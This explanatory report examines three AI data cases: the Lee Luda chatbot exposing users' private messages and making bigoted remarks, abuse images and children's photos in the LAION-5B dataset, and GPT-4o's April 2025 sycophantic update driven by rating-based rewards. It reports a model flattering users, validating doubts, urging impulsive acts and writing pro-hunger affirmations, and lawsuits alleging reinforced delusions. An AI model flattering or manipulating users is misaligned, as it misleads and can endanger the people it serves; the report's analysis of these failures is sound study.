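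The GitHub messages were online, along with some of the company's AI models, from October 2019 to January 2021. They also included 34 place names, people's gender, and whether the two people were friends or a couple. The place names identified districts and neighbourhoods, according to Park and a Korean press report by Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, but not according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary. The difference matters because an acquaintance might recognise someone from a first name, a neighbourhood and a relationship. Scatter Lab posted the sample, a tiny fraction of the training data, more than a year before Lee Luda's launch, although Verdict, a technology news site, wrote that the training data "was later uploaded to GitHub".

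### Abusive replies

Users also complained that Lee Luda made racist and homophobic remarks and insulted disabled people. Removing every name and address would not have prevented this, because a message can be abusive without identifying anyone.

Some of the stored messages may have been prejudiced from the start, while others could have become abusive only when the chatbot reused them. If a woman had once written "I can't stand them" about noisy neighbours, the software could have picked that sentence when a user asked what Lee Luda thought of gay people. A filter for offensive words would not catch it, because it contains none. Such mistakes are more likely if the scoring rule favours replies that fit the tone of a conversation and gives little weight to what they imply.

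Users' questions influenced the chatbot's replies, and some users deliberately tried to draw out sexual or hateful ones. This does not excuse Scatter Lab, which released the chatbot to a mostly teenage audience and could have expected some of them to test it. Nobody appears to have published how many abusive replies followed leading questions and how many came up in ordinary conversation.

### Discovery and suspension

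Users of Science of Love were among the first to notice the privacy problem. By 10 January 2021 they were protesting that Lee Luda seemed to have leaked their conversations. Choi wrote that real names, bank account numbers and account holders' names had reportedly appeared. Others started a hashtag campaign to shut the chatbot down.

Users could see that a reply contained a real-looking name, but they could rarely tell whose it was. The software copied its replies from a database, so Scatter Lab could have used a log of the conversations to find out which stored messages had gone to strangers and how often. No such count seems to be public.

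Scatter Lab apologised for failing to tell users specifically that it would use their data for new services. It offered to delete the data of anyone who objected and promised to add a notice and a confirmation step to its apps. It suspended Lee Luda that month, about three weeks after the launch, and apologised for the discriminatory remarks.

The regulator opened an investigation on 12 January. The next day, four civic groups, including the Lawyers for a Democratic Society, called for strict punishment, according to Choi Seok-jin's *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*. By the evening of 21 January, 286 people had signed up for a group lawsuit, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*.

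### The regulator's decision

On 28 April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It was the commission's first penalty against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. Jo reports that the total was made up of a 55.5 million won fine and a 47.8 million won penalty. The company also had to take corrective measures.

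In its central finding, on consent, the commission held that people who had only logged in to a relationship app could not have foreseen from the words "new service development" that their conversations would be used for a chatbot that might show them to others. Scatter Lab had therefore used the messages for Lee Luda beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

Other violations had little to do with how the chatbot worked. Scatter Lab had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent and had failed to destroy the data of people who had closed their accounts. It had also collected the data of more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, because none of its services checked users' ages. That figure includes children who only chatted with Lee Luda as well as users of the two relationship apps, so it is not a count of children whose messages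 the company used for training.

The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts it consulted had disagreed. Park explains that some people in the industry were uneasy because a company often does not know, when it collects data, what it will later build, and going back to everyone for fresh consent is difficult. The company therefore words its request vaguely, which makes the consent more likely to be invalid. Park suggests not punishing companies that miss some personal details without intent or gross negligence, and favours legislation defining fair uses of data.

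This argument is weaker for Scatter Lab than for a company that can no longer contact the people in its data. Scatter Lab's users were logging in to its apps, and the confirmation step it promised in January suggests that it could have asked them before it built the chatbot. It would still have had no easy way to ask the people those users had been writing to.

Neither Jo's account nor the Future of Privacy Forum's mentions an order to delete the model, a remedy US regulators have used in other cases. All eight violations concerned data protection, so the fine did not address the chatbot's abusive remarks. Even so, the AI Incident Database files a news report about the fine under an incident named for Lee Luda's offensive remarks about minorities.

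### The rebuilt chatbot

In 2022 Scatter Lab released a new version of Lee Luda. The company said that it had pseudonymised the training conversations by removing or replacing identifying details, and that the new model generated its own sentences.

Generating replies removes the most direct way a stored message could reach a stranger. Some risk remains because language models sometimes memorise and repeat passages from their training data, so the quality of the pseudonymisation still matters. A leak would also be harder to trace, because a generated reply comes with no record of the message it resembles. An outsider would need access to both the training data and the model to verify the company's claims.

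### The 2025 judgment

The group lawsuit took more than four years to reach a judgment. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent, according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was "scientific research" that did not require consent.

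The research argument can help a company in Korea if it does pseudonymise its data. In July 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) set aside a judgment in favour of five mobile-phone customers and sent the case back to a lower court. The customers wanted their operator to stop pseudonymising their data for purposes such as research and statistics. Scatter Lab's position was weaker because the regulator had found names and phone numbers in its training messages.

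The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won, or about $73 to $290. Scatter Lab appealed, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. The outcome of the appeal is unclear.

### What a sum per person measures

Such awards compensate people for distress. Under Korean law, people whose data a company has leaked through its own fault can claim up to 3 million won without proving that they suffered harm. But in December, in a case about a hacked website, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) held that the company can avoid paying if it proves that the leak caused no mental harm worth compensating. The claimant received nothing. Hackers had taken only an encrypted password and an email address with no name attached, and there was no sign of extra spam more than two years later.

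The Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, how sensitive the data were, whether they could be used to identify someone, whether a third party had seen them and how far they had spread. Most of these factors seem to favour Scatter Lab's users, whose messages were readable and often intimate. It is unclear whether the June judgment was based on the rule about leaks or on the ordinary rule, under which claimants have to show harm.

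An award of this kind is a poor measure of how much data a company took or what happened to that data. One user may have supplied 200 dull messages that never left the training data, and another may have supplied 50,000, including a message about an illness, which Lee Luda repeated to a stranger. A court without detailed logs cannot easily tell these users apart, so both could receive the same sum. The award also does not depend on what the messages were worth to Scatter Lab.

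Korean courts have awarded similar amounts for quite different intrusions. Asia Economy's *Court Recognizes 'Yogiotte' Liability for Damages Over Customer Data Leak* reports that customers of a hacked accommodation-booking company received 50,000 to 400,000 won each, depending on the extent of the damage. Hackers also stole the details of over 10 million members of the shopping site Interpark, and 2,400 of them sued and received 100,000 won each, a third of what they had claimed, according to Asia Economy's *Interpark Personal Information Leak Incident, Court Orders "Compensate 100,000 Won Each"*. Customers' names and phone numbers are much less revealing than years of messages between couples, so the Lee Luda awards may reflect what courts usually grant more than what the messages contained.

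Total compensation depends mostly on how many people sue. If 300 plaintiffs had each received the maximum, Scatter Lab would have owed 120 million won, slightly more than its fine. Paying all 600,000 users the minimum would have cost 60 billion won. The total would have been higher still if the people those users had messaged had known that the company had their messages and had sued too.

Scatter Lab's fine came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. In June 2026 a Seoul court upheld a much larger fine, about 6 billion won, against the payment company KakaoPay for passing the data of some 40 million people to Alipay without valid consent, as Sung (2026) reported in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*. That fine was nearly 60 times the size of Scatter Lab's but came to a similar amount per person, about 150 won.

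## LAION-5B and abuse images in a public training set

LAION-5B was a public list of links to 5.85 billion web pictures, with their captions. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it so that researchers outside large companies could study models trained on pictures and text. Developers also used it to train image generators, which produce a picture from a written description. Most people in the pictures had never heard of the dataset. In December 2023 a Stanford University researcher reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse.

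### How software filled the dataset

Each entry contained a picture's web address, its caption and a few measurements such as its height and width. LAION did not distribute the pictures, so anyone training a model had to use a program to download them from the original websites.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built the list from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their software extracted pictures that came with alt-text, a description that website owners add for people who cannot see the image. CLIP, a model made by OpenAI, then turned each picture and each caption into a set of numbers, and the software compared the two:

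similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u represents the picture and v the caption, and a higher result means a closer match. The software discarded English pairs scoring below 0.28 and other pairs scoring below 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion pictures. This step tested only whether a caption matched its picture. It did not check whether the picture was lawful or whether the person in it had agreed to its use, so a family photograph with an accurate caption would easily pass even without the family's consent.

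LAION also ran filters meant to remove illegal content. It tagged other sexual or offensive images but left most of them in, so that users could decide what to exclude. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that such filters were "far from perfect" and recommended the dataset for academic research only.

They called human control of a collection this large "intractable". Someone looking at one picture a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 800 years to see them all. Spot checks would not have helped much either. The Stanford study confirmed about one abuse image per 5.8 million entries, and at that rate a random sample of 10,000 pictures would have had less than a 0.2% chance of containing one.

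Companies used LAION's datasets for more than academic research. Stability AI helped pay for LAION-5B, according to 404 Media, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. Google trained the first version of its image generator, Imagen, partly on an earlier, smaller LAION dataset.

### The Stanford study

David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began his study in September 2023 after a tip from another researcher, Fortune (2023) reports. He published the results that December as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

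The study relied mainly on hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, and a researcher can check a collection against these lists without looking at any picture. An ordinary hash matches only exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match similar versions of an image.

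The hash lists are more reliable than most data in the earlier cases because people check every entry. Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse, review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. By the end of 2025, they were sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

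Thiel's team found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images, according to CKPG Today's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023). Outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of these, about a third. The team did not view abuse images. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers reported the matches to NCMEC and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

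The confirmed figure of 1,008 is a lower bound. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that the team evaluated only a subset of the files. Hash matching also misses any image that no child-protection organisation has seen, and the count includes only links that still worked in December 2023.

LAION later made its own count, described in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024). It compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and with hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links, including Stanford's 1,008, and thought most of the other links were probably dead. LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound and said this refuted claims that there were many thousands.

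That claim is too strong because the figure covers only material those organisations knew about in July 2024, and LAION used ordinary hashes, which can miss an altered copy of a known image. Still, known material made up only about 0.00004% of the dataset.

### Harm to the children pictured

The children in the abuse images were victims before LAION existed, and the dataset gave strangers another way to get those images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set had abuse material unless they "took some extraordinary measures to stop it". The Canadian centre learned that Canadian victims were among those pictured, and Lloyd Richardson of the centre called it "another slap in the face to victims".

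This harm does not depend on what any model later produces. It is also hard to measure, because the same images circulate in many other places and nobody can say how many further copies came from LAION-5B. NCMEC gives the example of one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to it.

Ordinary photographs of children were a separate problem. In June, Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in the dataset, and the next month Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 of Australian children. Some captions or web addresses gave the children's names. One caption gave the full names of two boys, their ages (3 and 4), and the name of their preschool in Perth. Another picture came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted" so that it would not appear in searches.

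The organisation had looked at less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. The true number of such photographs is certainly much higher, but it can't be estimated from this sample unless the researchers chose the entries at random, which they do not claim.

LAION confirmed the findings and promised to remove the links. It also urged families to take the pictures off the public web, arguing that this was the best protection. The advice was partly right, since deleting a link leaves the photograph online. But many families did not know anyone had collected their pictures, and schools or hired photographers had uploaded some of them.

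Human Rights Watch also said that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce identical copies of their training material, which LAION disputed. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which Stable Diffusion and Imagen produced images almost identical to training examples. Nobody has shown that a model reproduced these children's photographs.

Human Rights Watch also described at least 85 girls in Brazil and about 50 in Melbourne whose pictures others had turned into sexual deepfakes. In those cases someone took a girl's photographs from social media and altered them with an AI tool, which can be done whether or not her photographs are in LAION-5B.

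### Whether the abuse images made models more dangerous

Thiel's study showed that abuse images were in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and the Stanford Internet Observatory concluded that models had trained directly on such material. It is less clear how much this changed what the models could produce.

Image models can combine things they learned separately, so a model that has seen apples and armchairs in different pictures can draw an armchair shaped like an apple. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* reports that researchers thought AI tools were probably also producing abuse images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children. If so, a model could produce abuse images even if its training data contained none.

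Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the abuse images by training the same model with and without them, and the law would make that experiment very difficult. A thousand pictures among billions might have had little effect, or they might have had more than their number suggests if the model was trained repeatedly on copies of them.

Offenders also adapt models after their release. The UK government's factsheet on a new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, describes offenders training ordinary models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. An abusive picture made this way may depend more on the offender's data than on LAION's. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images the organisation recorded in 2025, or about 1%, were AI-generated. These images are evidence of real harm, but the count does not identify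 which training data made them possible.

### The takedown and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023. In *Safety Review for LAION 5B* (LAION, 2023), it said that it had zero tolerance for illegal content and that the takedown was temporary. After speaking to Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, it added that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation required the abuse material to be deleted immediately.

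LAION later complained that it had learned of the study from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner. Stanford had meanwhile reported the addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian centre, which, unlike LAION, could get the pictures removed from the websites that held them.

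LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion entries. It had removed all 2,236 matching links without opening them, along with 399 links supplied by Human Rights Watch, though it said it could confirm private information in only some of those. It also removed millions of other entries that its filters flagged as suspicious. The stricter of the two versions also leaves out most adult sexual content, which partly addresses the problem of combined concepts. Users must now give their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading either version.

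Thiel commended LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before Re-LAION-5B appeared, Runway ML removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Stanford had identified that version as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why it was still available. Runway said only that it was retiring research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

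### Why nobody could recall the old copies

Taking down LAION-5B stopped new downloads from LAION, but it did not affect copies of the list that people already had, pictures they had fetched with it, or datasets they had derived from it. As the Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out, no central authority hosts the data for such a dataset, so nobody can order a clean-up and check that everyone has complied.

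The study's recommendations therefore depended on cooperation. Fortune (2023) reports that Stanford asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them. In 2024, LAION offered an easier method, in which a laboratory compares its old copy with Re-LAION-5B and deletes everything missing from the new version. The comparison does not reveal which links were illegal, because the tens of millions of missing entries are mostly harmless. It is unclear how many laboratories used this method.

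Trained models were harder to fix than the dataset because a developer cannot delete individual pictures from a model. Cleaning the dataset does not change existing models. A developer can train a new model on clean data or try to remove the old data's influence, but neither changes the copies that thousands of people have already saved on their own computers. Runway could stop distributing Stable Diffusion, but it could not stop other people from using it.

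### The argument over open datasets

LAION maintains that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. Schuhmann and colleagues presented LAION-5B in 2022 as the first chance for outsiders to audit a dataset of this size. Most large companies kept theirs secret, so a researcher who found a fault in a model could not look for the cause in its training data. The Stanford study supports LAION's argument, since Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public.

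He still thought LAION should not have released the dataset as it did. In PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), he argues that a scrape of the entire internet should have stayed within a research operation, if anyone made it at all, and needed "a lot more rigorous attention" before an open release. 404 Media also found public chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of abuse material entering their datasets.

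An outsider was able to find the abuse images because the dataset was public, but this happened more than a year after LAION had published its paper, when many people already had copies. Hash lists of known abuse images existed before the release, and LAION now recommends that anyone compiling a dataset from the web work with child-protection organisations to use them. LAION could have checked the dataset first and still released it publicly. Its new access rules are a partial concession to the critics, since researchers can still inspect Re-LAION-5B but can no longer download it anonymously.

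### Personal data in a successor

DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, contains 12.8 billion captioned pictures, more than twice as many as LAION-5B. It also comes from Common Crawl, and its makers say the two datasets overlap substantially. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it in April 2025, used software to flag possible personal information and checked the flagged entries by hand. They found credit-card and passport numbers, and estimated that the full dataset contained at least 136,000 pictures of people's CVs.

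CommonPool's makers tried to protect privacy by blurring faces. In their tests, the face-detection software found about 91% of faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it missed at least 100 million pictures of real faces in the full dataset. Users can also turn the blurring off.

People can ask for their data to be removed, but they first have to know that a dataset contains it. One person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B was told that the website hosting them was responsible. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, and many began restricting AI developers in 2023. Those restrictions came too late for CommonPool, which uses copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022.

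European data-protection law covers personal information even when it is public, but privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt much of what people have made public themselves. Hong and colleagues argue that such exemptions let developers collect data indiscriminately.

### Abuse material in other training data

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported on a much smaller dataset of more than 700,000 images, which researchers used to build tools for detecting nudity. Its report, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, counts nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abuse or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The 680 images make up roughly one in 1,000 of the dataset, far more than the confirmed rate in LAION-5B, although the two counts used different criteria.

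The dataset had been available since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a model trained on it. The centre examined 50 of these works and found that 13 used the images and 29 used the model. The centre had the images removed from the site that distributed them, but copies and trained models remained, as they had with LAION-5B.

Companies have also begun to scan their private training data, and the resulting reports have caused confusion. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed that hundreds of thousands of Amazon's reports to NCMEC in 2025 came from such scans. NCMEC's form had only one box for AI, marked "Generative AI", and news reports had taken the numbers as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the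 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated images.

Amazon's software flagged 1,098,047 items as possible abuse material. After people reviewed them, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and withdrew its reports of the other 99.6%. It had deliberately set the software to flag too much, but even one wrong flag in every 5,000 files would produce a million false alarms in a scan of five billion.

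A developer can remove a million harmless pictures from a training set with almost no loss, but if it reports them, investigators have to deal with the reports. NCMEC said Amazon's reports contained no information it could act on. Amazon says it improved its detection in 2026, and NCMEC has confirmed that Amazon's reports became more useful. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports in 2025, besides Amazon's, of abuse material in AI training data.

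### Laws on testing and screening

Developers face a legal obstacle when testing whether a model can produce abuse images, because making such an image is a crime even in a safety test. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run these tests. Some campaigners told the BBC that more was needed (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*).

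The proposal became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026. The Act lets ministers create a legal defence for authorised testers. It also makes it an offence to possess, adapt or supply an image generator optimised for producing abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. Only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF (2026), and in August the official text still marked the image-generator offence for England and Wales as not yet in force. It is unclear whether ministers have authorised any testers.

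Testing a model is also different from checking its training data. BillTrack50's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) describes a US bill, introduced in July 2025, that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting abuse material in training datasets. The bill was still in committee in May 2026.

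New British rules for online platforms address the weakness of hash matching. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that large platforms will have to look for abuse material that nobody has identified before, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They do not apply to people who compile datasets, but they could reduce the amount of abuse material that future scrapes collect from the public web.

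## A ChatGPT update shaped by users' approval

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI said the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. One likely cause was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave ChatGPT's answers. The ratings accurately recorded what users clicked but were a poor guide to whether an answer was good for them.

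### How ratings become rewards

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company then trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by other models, before using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

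The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w is the weight the developer gives it. Nobody has rated a newly written answer, so developers commonly train a second model to predict how users would react, using past ratings as the labels.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares versions of the model trained with and without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of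 the flattery the ratings caused.

### Why a flattering answer can win

Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they plan to leave their jobs and start a business. Encouragement will lead 50 of them to lose their savings and will make little difference to the others. A flattering answer, which calls the plan brave, gets 900 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. A candid answer, which lists the risks, gets 700 and 300. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the average rewards are:

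flattering answer: (900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8

candid answer: (700 − 300) / 1,000 = 0.4

Most of the 50 will rate the answer before anything has gone wrong. Even if 40 of them later changed a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the flattering answer would still score 0.72. The candid answer would win only if the developer subtracted more than 8 extra points for each person harmed, and a thumbs-down subtracts only one.

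A primary reward signal that favors candor can keep user ratings from pushing a model toward flattery if it has enough weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.3, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.8. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins by 0.64 to 0.40. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.60 to 0.52. The weights OpenAI gave its reward signals are not public.

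### The tests and the rollback

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results. The A/B tests' measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could share the fault in the reward signal, just as an insurer's test records can contain the same wrong refusals as its training data.

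The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had seemed to like it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

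The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained in public. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and said the model sometimes called people divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a more worrying test in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who had asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

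By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, four days after the rollout started, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but it is unclear how many used the updated model.

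The public complaints do not contradict the test users' approval. Users may give a compliment a thumbs-up the first time but find it irritating by the tenth, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The complaints also came from people who chose to speak up, so they do not show what the typical user thought.

### Experiments on flattery

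The update was in use too briefly for long trials, but several groups have studied flattery by chatbots more generally. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average they sided with the writer in 51% of them.

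They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Participants either imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply, or discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot. Some received replies that endorsed their behaviour, and others received replies that disapproved of it. The table shows how the endorsed group's average ratings differed from the other group's.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
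|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with friendly or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the differences were about 1.0 and 0.5 points on seven-point scales. Participants also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, which supports the idea that people rate flattery highly even when it makes them less willing to apologise. The experiments measured judgements and intentions, so they don't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

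Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, so disapproval from the other chatbot may account for part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In a single-conversation study of 1,099 people, the researchers found that flattery did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The earlier experiments measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that the choice of comparison matters.

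Their longest study assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others. The flattering group's inclination to seek advice from the chatbot was also 0.37 points closer to their inclination to seek it from friends and family.

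In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three styles without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot as the one they most wanted to continue with. These participants were more likely than the other participants to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

An economics experiment with 1,500 participants found less reason for concern. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each participant ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together,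 compared with people who had no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers the economists surveyed, 82.3% had expected the opposite.

When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the difference in arguments rose to 59 points and the moderating effect shrank. Even so, the chatbot did not push people further apart than having no chatbot did. The researchers suggest that people partly discount flattery they expect and still learn something from the advice. A one-sided adviser may do less damage in a task with clear rules than in a quarrel where it has heard only one person's version.

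The extra flattery also made participants rate the chatbot as less useful. This is consistent with the preference for flattery in the other two studies, which compared flattering chatbots with disapproving, challenging or carefully neutral ones. People may like some validation but dislike a lot of it. If so, the April update was more flattering than many users wanted, and the ratings OpenAI collected did not clearly show this.

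### A bad goal or a misread label

One could see the update as a bad choice of goal rather than a data fault. The ratings were real, and cleaning them would have changed nothing. OpenAI decided to reward approval, decided how much weight to give it, and released the result despite its testers' doubts.

But a thumbs-up is also a label, and it records only that someone liked an answer at that moment. OpenAI misread it as a sign that the answer was good, much as Optum used the cost of care as a sign of need. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that some users feared ChatGPT's flattery would validate harmful thoughts, while others valued it as emotional support. The same click could therefore mean that an answer was correct or merely comforting. Ratings are also selective labels, since they exist only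 for answers that someone chose to rate.

People may even give a correct answer a low rating because it contradicts what they believe. In an experiment described in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a participant presented a mistaken theory about a technical problem to a chatbot designed to flatter less. Its answer contradicted the theory, but the participant still believed the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. Most participants did not notice how flattery was affecting the chatbots' answers.

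A more specific question can produce a better label. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people answered questions about uncritical agreement, excessive deference and excitement. Highly sycophantic chatbots scored 2.32 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. A developer could reward helpfulness and subtract points for a high score on such a scale, but would still have to decide how many points to subtract.

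Whether the label or the goal was at fault depends partly on what OpenAI wanted. Its published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the ratings were a faulty proxy for the company's stated aim. However, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states filed lawsuits on 14 October 2026 citing the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and increase engagement. If a court accepted that claim, approval would have been a fairly good label for what the company wanted, and the fault would lie more with the goal.

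### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager who were allegedly injured by ChatGPT. Four of the seven had died by suicide. A Japanese archive of corporate incidents, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), summarises the cases and cites the Associated Press. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was overly sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

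In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the proceeding. The families' cases were still before the court on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

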